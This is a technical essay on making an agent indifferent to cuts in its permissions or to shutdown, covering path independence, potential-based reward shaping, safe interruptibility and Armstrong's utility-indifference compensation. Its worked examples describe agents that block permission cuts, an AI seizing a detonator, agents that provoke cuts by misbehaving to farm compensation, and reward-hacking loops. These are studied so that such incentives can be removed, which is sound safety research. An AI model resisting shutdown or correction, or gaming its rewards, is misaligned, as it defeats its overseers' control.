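The forecast is the hardest to control, because the agent computes it from its own history. Suppose an agent has neither permission and expects a shutdown with probability one half. It values its state at 1, as the counter agent does after a joint cut. An agent that resents past cuts could therefore appear to be merely pessimistic about future ones. The specification has to require that the forecast be accurate, not just that g contain one.

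Most other facts about the route should stay out of g, including the number, order, size and timing of the cuts. A running total of the losses is harmless if it is the same on every route, because the agent can't use it to infer which route it took. The sum of the squared losses should stay out because it differs between all three routes and so identifies the route exactly.

The agent can keep its records. The part that makes forecasts can use the whole history, as long as the part that assigns utilities receives only g.

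### Evidence and grievance

As in the earlier example of foresight, an agent with only web access left may expect that, with probability p, it will lose that too before it can do any more work. It then values its state at 6(1 − p) + 2p, which is 5.6 at p = 0.1 and 4 at p = 0.5.

The agent may rightly make different forecasts if it reaches this state by different routes. If the operator removed code execution all at once during routine maintenance, the agent might put p at 0.1. If the operator first confined code execution to an isolated test environment and removed it a day later, that looks like gradual tightening, and the agent might put p at 0.5. An agent that values its state at 5.6 in the first case and 4 in the second is using its history as evidence.

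The counter agent uses its history as a grievance. Even if it is certain to keep web access, it values its state at 5 after one cut and 4 after two. The agent that used its history as evidence also reached 4, because it expected a further cut, so a single valuation can't show how an agent is using its history. The operator can tell the two agents apart by giving a credible assurance that web access will stay. The agent that used its history as evidence then moves to 6 on both routes, while the counter agent stays at 5 and 4.

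Expecting a restriction and holding a grievance also lead to different conduct. An agent that expects to lose web access has good reason to do its web work first, which its operator would also want. A grievance doesn't help the agent decide how to do the task, and at most it leads the agent to abandon work that is still worth doing.

Haskell makes a similar distinction between memory that serves beliefs and memory that serves tastes, and shows that the two can be separated under some further conditions. In what Haskell calls entangled preferences, the same memory affects both. Haskell's belief category also includes the agent's attitude to risk and ambiguity, so it is broader than evidence as used here. An agent could grow more averse to gambles with every cut while its forecasts stayed the same, and a check on its tastes alone would not detect the change. A specification should therefore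 hold attitudes to risk fixed as well.

If the agent is allowed to use evidence, its conduct can still depend on the route, even if it bears no grievance. As the earlier examples showed, an agent that expects a second cut may block the first. Forbidding evidence would be worse, because the agent would have to ignore good information about what it will be able to do. The specification has to remove the reason to resist in some other way.

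### What past cuts leave behind in training

Past restrictions can affect an agent's trained behaviour even if its utility function takes no account of them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, and it earns nothing. The expected reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, which gives the robot more incentive to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

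Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning, in the limit, to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step they move that estimate towards a target, which depends on the reward r, the next state s′ and an action a′ there:

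- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

When the operator forces a bad action, Q-learning still updates its estimates with the value of the best one, so it is safely interruptible. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, so its estimates fall wherever interruptions are common. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with a discount factor of 0.5, one routine gives a reward of 0.9 per step and has a value of 1.8. A better routine gives 1 per step and has a value of 2, but it passes through a state where the operator can interrupt. If the operator does so at least half the time, the second routine's value falls to at most 1.75, and an agent that includes interruptions in its estimates permanently settles on the first. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it calculates its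 target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has forced a different one.

These proofs assume a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. They also assume that the probability that a button press takes effect rises only gradually toward 1 during training, because an agent that was always stopped at the same place might never explore beyond it. The results hold in the limit of infinite training and give no bound on how much past interruptions still influence an agent after finite training.

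Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that policy-gradient methods, which developers widely use to train language models, are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

The result for Q-learning does not directly apply to cuts in permissions. An interruption overrides the agent's next action but leaves the task unchanged, whereas a cut changes which actions are available. If training represents cuts as changes of state, even Q-learning learns where and how often they occur.

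Safe interruptibility prevents the agent from treating past interruptions as a grievance, but also from using them as evidence about future ones. An agent that acts as though no more interruptions will come has in effect set p to zero. It values web access at 6 even when it is about to lose it, so it has no reason to do its web work first. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem for scheduled interruptions, such as one every night at two. They want the agent to prepare for these to limit the damage to its tasks, and think this may need a completely different solution.

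### Goals that need memory

Besides what path independence requires, g must hold whatever the agent needs for its ordinary goals. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain goals, such as to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, the reward can't depend on which way the agent was moving before.

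For example, suppose an operator wants to compare two tools, and asks the agent to use web access for one job and code execution for the other, in either order. Let a_W and a_C be the rewards for using web access and code execution on the first job, and b_W and b_C those on the second. Using web access and then code execution must earn more than using web access twice, so a_W + b_C > a_W + b_W, and hence b_C > b_W. Using code execution and then web access must earn more than using code execution twice, so a_C + b_W > a_C + b_C, and hence b_W > b_C. No rewards satisfy both inequalities. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of this form that reward machines can express and Markov rewards can't. Recording the first choice in the state solves the problem, but adds an item to g.

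Goals that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in almost every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists, so a designer can check whether one exists before adding memory. The check has to cover all permission sets together, because an agent that loses permissions in effect moves from one environment to another. Abel and colleagues show that a goal may be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

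*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended the negative results to three classes of goals. If a designer has several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the intended ordering of policies only if that ordering comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. It can't, for instance, make the agent favour whichever reward has accumulated least so far, because the right choice depends on the past. It also can't express most forms of risk aversion, or most goals about what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the starting state. Wanting an operator to always be able to make a further cut is similar to this last kind of goal. But an ordinary reward can penalise the failure of the operator's controls if the state records whether they still work.

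These results hold because Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markov reward always exists, provided that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the other policies matters.

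*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists constrained and lexicographic goals among those that go beyond Markov reward. The two have very different consequences for path independence. A *constrained* goal maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity within a limit. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the best policy for such a goal can depend on where the agent started. If an operator capped an agent's expected number of refusals, the agent might behave differently with web access alone depending on whether it started that way or with both permissions.

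A *lexicographic* goal puts one objective strictly ahead of another and uses the lower one only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues obtain such goals by dropping continuity from the classical conditions and keeping memorylessness. The utility becomes a list of numbers, compared from the first entry onwards, and follows the rule

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

where e is an event, r(e) is a list of rewards, and Γ(e) is a matrix that takes the place of the multiplier. They also study the case where one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. Two numbers are then enough: the probability of avoiding that outcome, less 1, and the expected utility if the agent avoids it.

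If discounting is strong enough to keep returns finite, some policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting point. A designer could therefore rank avoiding defiance of an authorised cut above every other goal without requiring the agent to remember its route. Shakerinava and colleagues caution that such lexicographic goals suit only objectives that nobody would trade against each other. An agent with this priority would abandon all its remaining work to reduce the chance of defying a cut by one in a billion.

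## Writing path independence as an axiom and checking it with loops

Memorylessness and additivity both allow a fixed penalty for every cut. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule out this penalty with their strongest axiom, *path-obliviousness*. They had in mind goals where only the result matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming, unlike diving or figure skating, where it matters how the athlete performs.

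### The axiom

Take two lotteries L and M over trajectories that start from a state s, and two more, L̃ and M̃, that start from a state s̃. Suppose L̃ leads to each final state with the same probability as L does, and M̃ with the same probability as M. Then for any other lotteries N and K and any probability p,

pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)K if and only if pL̃ + (1−p)N ≿ pM̃ + (1−p)K

How strongly the agent prefers one gamble to another can depend only on the probability each gamble gives to each final state. N and K measure the strength of that preference by what the agent would give up elsewhere. Additivity lets only the past vary and keeps the future fixed, while path-obliviousness lets everything vary except the probabilities of the final states.

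It follows that the agent is indifferent between any two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ with the same start and end. Let L be τ₁ and M be τ₂, and then swap them, so that L̃ is τ₂ and M̃ is τ₁. The axiom allows the swap because both end in the same state. If N and K are the same lottery, they drop out, which leaves

τ₁ ≿ τ₂ if and only if τ₂ ≿ τ₁

The agent can compare any two trajectories, so at least one of these holds, and therefore both do. The agent with a penalty of 1 per cut fails here because it prefers one joint cut to two separate ones.

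### From the axiom to a potential

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that an agent that meets the four classical conditions is path-oblivious exactly when some function φ gives each state a number such that

u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s)

for every trajectory τ from s to s′. This φ is the potential. The proof assumes that there is a state s₀ from which the agent can reach every other state, and it has three steps:

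1. Path-obliviousness implies additivity, so the utility of a trajectory is the sum of the utilities of its parts.
2. Give φ(s₀) any value. For each other state s, choose a route from s₀ to s and set φ(s) = φ(s₀) + u(route). It doesn't matter which route we choose, because all routes from s₀ to s have the same utility.
3. Take any trajectory τ from s to s′, and put a route τ₀ from s₀ to s in front of it. The combined trajectory runs from s₀ to s′, so its utility is φ(s′) − φ(s₀). By additivity it is also u(τ₀) + u(τ), which equals φ(s) − φ(s₀) + u(τ). Hence u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s).

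Conversely, suppose utilities are differences in a potential. They are then additive, so moving the start of both gambles from s to s̃ adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, and the axiom holds. The potential is unique except for its zero point and unit.

For permissions, the full set can serve as s₀, because cuts lead from it to every other set. If an operator deploys agents with different starting sets, none of which contains all the others, we can use the empty set instead. Cuts lead from every other set to the empty set, so we can define φ(s) as minus the utility of any such route from s, and the same argument works.

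In the running example, the value of the remaining work is a potential, so every route from the full set to the empty set has a utility of 2 − 10 = −8. The theorem doesn't determine which potential the designer should choose, and only a constant φ makes the agent indifferent to every cut.

### Checking every loop

The second step of the proof also provides a test. Draw a point for each state and an arrow for each cut, and label each arrow with the utility that the agent's evaluation assigns to that cut. Then proceed as follows:

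1. Choose a *spanning tree*, a set of arrows that connects every state to the start without forming a loop.
2. Give the start any number, and work outwards along the tree, adding the label of each arrow to get the number for the next state.
3. For each arrow outside the tree, compare its label with the difference between the numbers at its two ends.

If all the labels match, those numbers are a potential, and the total for any route is the difference between the numbers at its two ends. If a label doesn't match, that arrow and part of the tree form a loop whose total isn't zero, and the evaluation has failed.

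When the operator can remove any group of permissions at once, the simplest tree consists of the single cuts from the full set to each other set. The table uses this tree for two evaluations, one that counts only the value lost and one that adds a penalty of 1 per cut. Brackets enclose the predicted labels for arrows outside the tree.

| Cut | In the tree? | Value lost | Value lost, plus 1 per cut |
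|---|---|---|---|
| Both → web only | yes | −4 | −5 |
| Both → code only | yes | −5 | −6 |
| Both → neither | yes | −8 | −9 |
| Web only → neither | no | −4 (−4) | −5 (−4) |
| Code only → neither | no | −3 (−3) | −4 (−3) |

The evaluation that counts only the value lost passes, and the other fails on both remaining arrows. A different tree would give the same verdict, but the mismatches could appear on different arrows. For instance, if the tree reaches the empty set through the set containing only web access, the arrow from the set containing only code execution matches, and only the direct cut doesn't. A mismatch therefore shows that some loop is inconsistent, but not which cut the designer should correct.

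The test has to include joint cuts, meaning removing both permissions at once. If the designer draws only the four arrows that remove one permission at a time, the designer won't notice the penalty, because both orders total −10.

With ten permissions, there are 58,025 cuts between permission sets. The tree uses 1,023 of them, which leaves 57,002 comparisons to make instead of comparing more than 102 million routes. Each comparison checks removing several permissions at once against removing the same permissions in two steps. Currency traders make a similar check, because consistent exchange rates leave no profit in going through a third currency. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows that if every pair of goods can be exchanged, checking every group of three goods in this way is enough to guarantee that each good has a consistent price.

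The same paper measures how inconsistent a set of comparisons is by finding the potential that fits it with the smallest squared error. For the evaluation with the penalty, the best fit is 10 with both permissions, 5.25 with web access only, 4.25 with code execution only and 0.5 with neither. The agent rates each single cut as 0.25 worse than this fit implies, and the joint cut as 0.5 less bad. The squared errors add up to 0.5, compared with zero for the evaluation without the penalty.

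None of this helps if the designer chooses the wrong states. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the example of a graph that splits into two branches that never meet again. No two states have more than one route between them, so any reward passes a test that compares routes with the same start and end. The same happens if an agent's state includes its complete log, so the designer has to choose the summary g before drawing the graph.

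### Discounting and waiting steps

With discounting, the number of steps in a route affects its total. Jenner and colleagues adapt the idea of a potential to this case. Their model is a conservative force in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends only on the heights at the two ends. They define the *gradient* of a potential Φ as the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

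which reinforcement learning already knew as *potential shaping*. Along a route of T steps, the discounted rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), since the intermediate potentials cancel. The total still depends on T. Jenner and colleagues therefore call a reward *finitely conservative* if it gives the same total to any two routes with the same start, end and length. Without the condition on length, almost no reward would qualify. A reward is *conservative* if it gives the same total to all endless trajectories from the same start, and they prove that these rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

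Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is the value of the remaining work. A single cut from 10 to 2 scores 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −8.2. Making the same reduction in two cuts scores 0.81 × 2 − 10 = −8.38, whichever permission goes first. The second score is lower only because it includes one more step of discounting, so comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest that the agent minds two cuts more than one.

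For a fair comparison, we give the shorter route an extra step in which nothing happens. If the agent waits first, with both permissions, that step scores 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 and the cut that follows adds 0.9 × −8.2 = −7.38, for a total of −8.38. If the cut comes first, it scores −8.2 and waiting with neither permission adds 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 − 2) = −0.18, which gives the same total. The route with two small cuts also totals −8.38.

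The waiting steps need these scores. If waiting scored 0, the agent would score −7.38 for waiting and then losing its permissions, but −8.2 for losing them at once and then waiting, so it would have a motive to delay the cut. The waiting score also fixes the zero point of the potential, which is otherwise arbitrary. In their proof, Jenner and colleagues pad the shorter routes with waiting steps at the start, and calculate the starting state's potential as the waiting score divided by γ − 1. Here that is −1 ÷ −0.1 = 10.

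They also give a test that needs no tree and compares only *diamonds*, which are pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. The test is sufficient if any two steps out of the same state can continue to a common state. They don't discuss permissions, but permission sets with waiting steps meet this condition, because if one step removes the set A and another removes B, the next step can remove whatever is left of both. So a designer has to check only that every pair of successive cuts has the same total as a wait followed by the joint cut, including the case where the joint cut comes first and the wait second. The order of the cuts needs no separate check, since the totals for both orders must match the total for the same wait and joint cut.

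An undiscounted evaluation avoids the complication, because waiting then scores 0 and the number of steps has no effect.

### Giving permissions back

So far, every arrow has represented a cut in permissions. Operators also restore permissions, and an evaluation that is consistent across cuts alone can become inconsistent once restorations are included.

Suppose a designer compensates the agent for each cut by adding a bonus to its utility: 4 for losing code execution from the full set, 5 for losing web access and 8 for losing both at once. A second cut adds 4 if code execution was lost first, or 3 if web access was. These bonuses pass the loop test, with a potential of 0 for both permissions, 4 for web access only, 5 for code execution only and 8 for neither. Suppose the operator then removes code execution and later restores it, and the designer has specified no deduction for its return.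 The agent again has work worth 10, and it keeps the bonus of 4. Each repetition adds another 4, so even if provoking a cut uses up 1 unit of work, the agent gains a net 3 per cycle. If an operator ties permissions to evidence about the agent's behaviour, the agent could provoke cuts by misbehaving and regain its permissions by behaving well.

The loop test detects the fault once the graph includes an arrow for the restoration. The potential falls from 4 to 0 along that arrow, so its label must be −4, and a label of 0 fails the test.

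If the operator takes back whatever the agent received for losing that permission, the total payment can still depend on the route. Suppose the agent loses code execution and then web access, receiving 4 each time, and the operator then restores code execution and takes back 4. The agent now has code execution only and a net payment of 4. If it had lost only web access, it would be in the same state with a payment of 5. The correct charge for restoring code execution is 3, the difference between the potentials of the states before and after the restoration, whatever the agent received earlier.

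Rewards of this kind have misled learning agents before. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of the problem. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forwards and back then totals −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so an agent that doesn't discount gets more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move in the wrong direction, the same pair of moves totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

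*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a one-way bonus on current learning software. Agents had to cross a small grid through the only opening in a wall or a strip of lava, and earned a bonus for each step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal. Around any closed loop, such a bonus adds up to half the total movement of the potential, up and down, so removing and restoring code execution, which moves the potential by 4 each way, earns 4. None of the 20 runs with the bonus learned the task, and nearly all the final agents' episodes contained loops. In episodes that ran out of time, the one-way bonus added 11 or more units of reward, compared with about 2 to 2.5 when the same distance was used as a true potential.

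### Why a path-independent term leaves behaviour unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses that are not differences in a potential. They proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Over an endless trajectory, the discounted sum of the added terms is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence. The value of taking action a in state s therefore changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in that state changes by the same amount, so the agent ranks them as before. This holds for any policy the agent follows afterwards, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

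A designer therefore cannot make an agent accept cuts by adding a path-independent reward. The agent in our example blocks the loss of both permissions because blocking leaves it with 4 and accepting leaves it with 2. Suppose we add a potential of 0 for having both permissions and 8 for having neither, with γ = 0.9. Accepting the cut now brings an immediate reward of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is more than the gap of 2. But each later step without permissions subtracts 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the discounted sum of these deductions is exactly 7.2, so they cancel the reward. Blocking adds and subtracts nothing, so the agent still compares 2 with 4 and blocks.

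A term that is path-independent over the whole state graph thus can neither remove nor create a motive to resist. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any additive term of another form may change which policies are optimal unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues strengthened this by showing that partial knowledge, such as which states can follow which, often doesn't help. The converse still holds if, as far as the designer knows, the agent's action could decide which of the possible next states occurs. A designer can't rule that out for an agent that might influence which cuts it receives.

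The designer has to decide which arrows the requirement covers. A penalty of 3 for blocking a cut would reduce the value of blocking from 4 to 1, and the agent would accept the cut. Blocking returns the agent to the permissions it had, so if the state doesn't record the attempt, the penalty creates a loop that totals −3 and fails a test over the whole graph. The test should therefore cover the operator's authorised cuts and restorations but not the agent's acts of resistance. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) suggests a penalty of this sort, a negative reward whenever an object enters a safety zone around the agent's processor and the hardware that receives its messages.

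The theorem is about the best policies, and training may not find them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that, in simple cases, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with Φ as its estimate of each state's value. Enough training corrects the estimate, but until then the potential affects what the agent tries. On the grid with a wall and a narrow field of view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that 3 of 10 runs with a potential based on the shortest path never learned the task, although all the runs without one did. They could not explain the failure. A designer who adds a path-independent reward should therefore expect no change in the agent's final preferences, but can't assume that a partly trained agent will behave as it would without the reward.

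### Tasks that end

The theorem depends on what happens at the end of a trajectory. For endless tasks, Bahrpeyma's conditions are that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, so the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to zero as T grows. An unbounded potential could grow faster than the discount factor shrinks it. Without discounting, Klassen requires that every policy eventually reach a state with zero potential, which the agent can't leave and where it earns no more reward.

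If a task stops after a limited number of steps, the last term remains, and it depends on where the agent ends up. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards for moving to them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ respectively, so the agent chooses the worse one whenever γ is above 10/99. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if it stops only because time is up. A state that ends one run can keep its usual potential in another. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that practical learning algorithms always work with a limited horizon, so the problem also arises in tasks that are endless in theory.

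The remedy can have side effects during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials that rose towards zero at the goal, and also set the potential to zero in the lava, since falling in ended the run. A step into the lava halfway along the path then earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. This can't make the lava optimal, because the total bonus is the same whether a run ends in the lava or at the goal. But early in training, 53% of runs with the straight-line potential ended in the lava, compared with 23% of runs without one. An agent in training might likewise seek a cut that brings an immediate bonus, before it has learned that later charges cancel the bonus.

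The only path-independent payment that changes the behaviour of an agent facing cuts is a potential that remains at the end. Suppose the task ends, there is no discounting, and the agent keeps the potential of its final permission set, which is 8 with neither permission and 0 with both. Accepting the joint cut is worth 2 + 8 = 10 and blocking it is worth 4, so the agent accepts. It would also have finished with 10 if no cut had come. But an agent that completes all its work and then loses both permissions finishes with 18, so once its work is done it has a reason to get its permissions cut. To avoid this, the payment would have to depend on how much work the cut prevented, which can't be determined from the final permission set alone.

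## Compensating the agent for each cut

The agent's compensation for a cut depends on how much work the cut prevents. It equals the agent's expected value just before the cut minus its expected value just after, so an agent that has finished its work receives nothing. The idea began as a way to destroy a machine whose goals nobody fully understood.

### Indifference to a chance event

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would have no reason to do so if it valued its own destruction as highly as the success of its plan. But to set those two utilities equal by hand, a designer would need to know how much the AI would value its plan, and a designer who knew that would instead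 give the plan no value to the AI.

Armstrong instead makes the detonation depend on a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement. The explosives go off if X = 1 and not if X = 0. Let E be a set of possible worlds that share the same history up to X, and let E₁ and E₀ be the parts of E in which X is 1 and 0. Let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the expected utilities of those two parts. For every world ω in E₁, the AI's utility changes from u(ω) to

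v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

and for all other worlds it stays the same. E₁ and E₀ now have the same expected utility. The worlds within E₁ keep their order, so the AI still cares what happens after the event. Armstrong proves that its decisions before X are the same whatever the probability that X = 1, so the designer can make detonation almost certain without giving the AI a reason to prevent it.

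The same rule works for permissions. Suppose an order to remove both web access and code execution takes effect only if X = 1. The agent's remaining work is worth 2 if X = 1 and 10 if X = 0, so the rule adds 8 to every world in which the order takes effect. The rule recalculates this compensation for each history, whereas a fixed payoff for shutdown has to be set correctly in advance.

Both outcomes of X must remain possible. If the AI worked out that X = 0 could not happen, calculating U(E₀) would mean dividing zero by zero, which is one reason Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to a coin toss. People couldn't sort all possible worlds into groups with the same history, and leaving the sorting to the AI may be dangerous. However, the rule also works with coarser groups, because X has the same probability in all of them, so people can check the AI's calculation on any groups they can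 recognise.

### Changing what the agent pursues

In 2015 Armstrong applied the idea to an agent that pursues one utility function, u, and then receives a signal to pursue another, v. A chance event almost always lets the signal through (written u→v), but very occasionally blocks it for good (u→u). Before the signal the agent maximises u + C, where C is a constant left over from earlier changes. After the signal it maximises

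U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

Each term has its own role:

- v is what the agent pursues from now on.
- −E(v | u→v) subtracts what the agent expects to get from v, so it has no reason to seek a change to a utility that is easy to satisfy.
- +E(u | u→u) adds what the agent would have expected from u if the signal had failed, so it has no reason to avoid the change.
- C carries forward the compensation for earlier changes.

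Once the change has happened, everything except v is a constant. Constants can't affect the agent's later choices, so the agent doesn't need to remember them.

Armstrong proves that the agent maximises only u before the change and only v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof requires that the agent's achievable utility be bounded. If the agent can decide, without reducing how much u it achieves, whether it will later pursue v or some third utility w, it is indifferent between them, because the subtraction cancels its expected gain in either case. If w is u itself, the agent is indifferent to whether it changes at all. It is also indifferent between actions that affect only how much v it will later achieve.

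The agent plans as if no change were coming. Suppose it can raise u by 3 now or by 4 next week, but not both, and knows that it will switch to v in the meantime. Waiting scores better because E(u | u→u) includes the 4 that the agent would have gained if the signal had failed. So it waits, and never raises u because it has switched to v by then.

### Corrective rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, restated the rule for agents that learn from rewards. If an agent is to switch from reward R to reward R′ after step t, it receives a *corrective reward* just after the switch:

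C = V*(R) − V(R′, π)

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected to get from R after that point, and V(R′, π) is what it expects to get from R′ if it follows its own policy π. Before the switch, its expected total is V(R′, π) + V*(R) − V(R′, π), which equals V*(R), so it does best by maximising R. After the switch, C no longer changes, so only R′ matters.

The example is a robot at a concert venue where half the visitors are old enough to drink. At the entrance, the robot can give a visitor a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification. It loses 1 each time it asks. It can also judge by appearance, which is right two times in three. A person checks 1% of the visitors whom the robot didn't ask for identification and corrects any mistakes, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake. Later, it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses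 1 for each one it serves to someone without.

If the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, its chance of a penalty is 1/300 per visitor. Half the visitors get wristbands, so it expects 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300. If it gives everyone a wristband, the chance of a penalty rises to 1/200, but it can sell a drink to everyone who isn't caught. It expects 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100, so it gives everyone a wristband.

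The corrective reward subtracts the expected income from drinks, which is 1/2 under the first policy and 199/200 under the second. This leaves the robot with −1/300 under the first and −1/200 under the second, so it judges by appearance again. Once it is at the bar, it still serves anyone with a wristband.

Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, put all such methods into one formula. If an agent changes from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁, the correction is

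V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

If someone interrupts a Q-learning agent, the correction is zero, because the reward stays the same and the agent's estimates don't depend on the policy it follows. But a permission cut removes some of the actions over which Q-learning takes its maximum, so the two values differ, and the correction compensates the agent for the cut.

### Several cuts in a row

None of these papers covers a series of partial cuts, but the rule extends directly to such a series. Suppose that the agent finishes no work between cuts and that each valuation assumes the agent will keep its remaining permissions.

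| Route | Compensation | Work still possible | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Web access first | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Code execution first | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Both at once | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The agent's total is also 10 units between cuts. After losing code execution, for instance, it has 4 in compensation and work worth 6. If it could block the joint cut with effort worth 6 units, blocking would leave it with 4 and accepting would leave it with 10, so it accepts. Expecting a second cut no longer gives it a reason to block the first, since it would receive compensation for both.

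In practice the agent works between cuts and learns more about its task. Let the permission sets be S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, and let hᵢ be the history up to cut i, which reduces Sᵢ₋₁ to Sᵢ. Let Vᵢ(h) be the total utility that the agent expects after history h if it keeps the permissions in Sᵢ, counting work already done as well as work to come. The compensation for cut i is then

Cᵢ = Vᵢ₋₁(hᵢ) − Vᵢ(hᵢ)

Adding up the payments and grouping the terms by permission set gives

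C₁ + … + Cₙ = V₀(h₁) − Vₙ(hₙ) + Σ [Vᵢ(hᵢ₊₁) − Vᵢ(hᵢ)]

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n − 1. The first two terms depend only on the state at the first cut and the state after the last. Each term in the sum is the change in one valuation between two cuts. If nothing happens between cuts these changes are zero, and the intermediate values cancel completely.

Suppose the agent loses code execution and then discovers the website it needs is better or worse than it expected. Its work with web access is now worth 8 or 4, with equal probability, instead of 6. The operator then removes web access, which leaves work worth 2. The second payment is 6 or 2. Added to the first payment of 4, this brings total compensation to 10 or 6, so the agent ends with 12 or 8. The average is still 10, which is what the agent gets if it loses both permissions at the start, but a single run can end above or below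 that.

The changes average to zero if the agent works as well as its valuation assumes and its estimates are accurate, including its estimate of what the arrival of a cut reveals. The valuation is then a martingale, meaning that the agent's present expectation equals the average of its later ones. If the agent wastes 1 unit of web work between the cuts, its valuation falls from 6 to 5 and it receives 1 unit less at the second cut, so compensation does not reward idleness.

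The average must include the runs without a second cut. If the operator removes web access only when the website turns out to be good, every run with two cuts ends at 12 and every run with one cut ends at 8. A tester who looked only at runs with two cuts would wrongly conclude that the agent gains from a second cut.

Armstrong gives the corresponding result for changes of utility, that no change alters the expected value of U. It follows that

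E(C₁ + … + Cₙ) = E(u₀ | u₀→u₀) − E(uₙ | uₙ₋₁→uₙ)

where u₀ is the first utility function and uₙ is the last. This is the average of the general sum when the changes between cuts average to zero. It contains no intermediate terms because it describes only the average, so a specification that relies on it guarantees path independence in expectation and not in every run.

### Exchanging the order of work and cuts

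For cuts that all happen in one state of the world, compensation is the difference between two potentials. Under the theorem described in the previous section, rewards of this kind leave the agent's best policy unchanged. But compensation can still change what the agent does, because it depends on the order in which work and cuts happen.

Suppose the agent can build a tool that makes its web and coding work worth 3 more in total, but building it uses up 1 of the 2 units of work that need no permissions. If the agent builds the tool first, its work is worth 12 with both permissions and 1 with neither, so the joint cut brings 11 in compensation and the agent ends with 12. If the cut comes first, it brings 8 in compensation, and the agent ends with 9 if it then builds the tool. Both orders leave the agent with the tool and no permissions, but its compensation is 3 higher when it builds the tool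 first.

A graph that included both the agent's work and the cuts would therefore fail the loop test, so the theorem does not apply. An agent that would otherwise block the joint cut can accept it.

The tool also illustrates Armstrong's theorem. The agent would not build the tool after the cut, but it builds it beforehand, even if it knows the cut is coming and the tool will go unused. The agent neglects the future in this way because it is indifferent to the cut.

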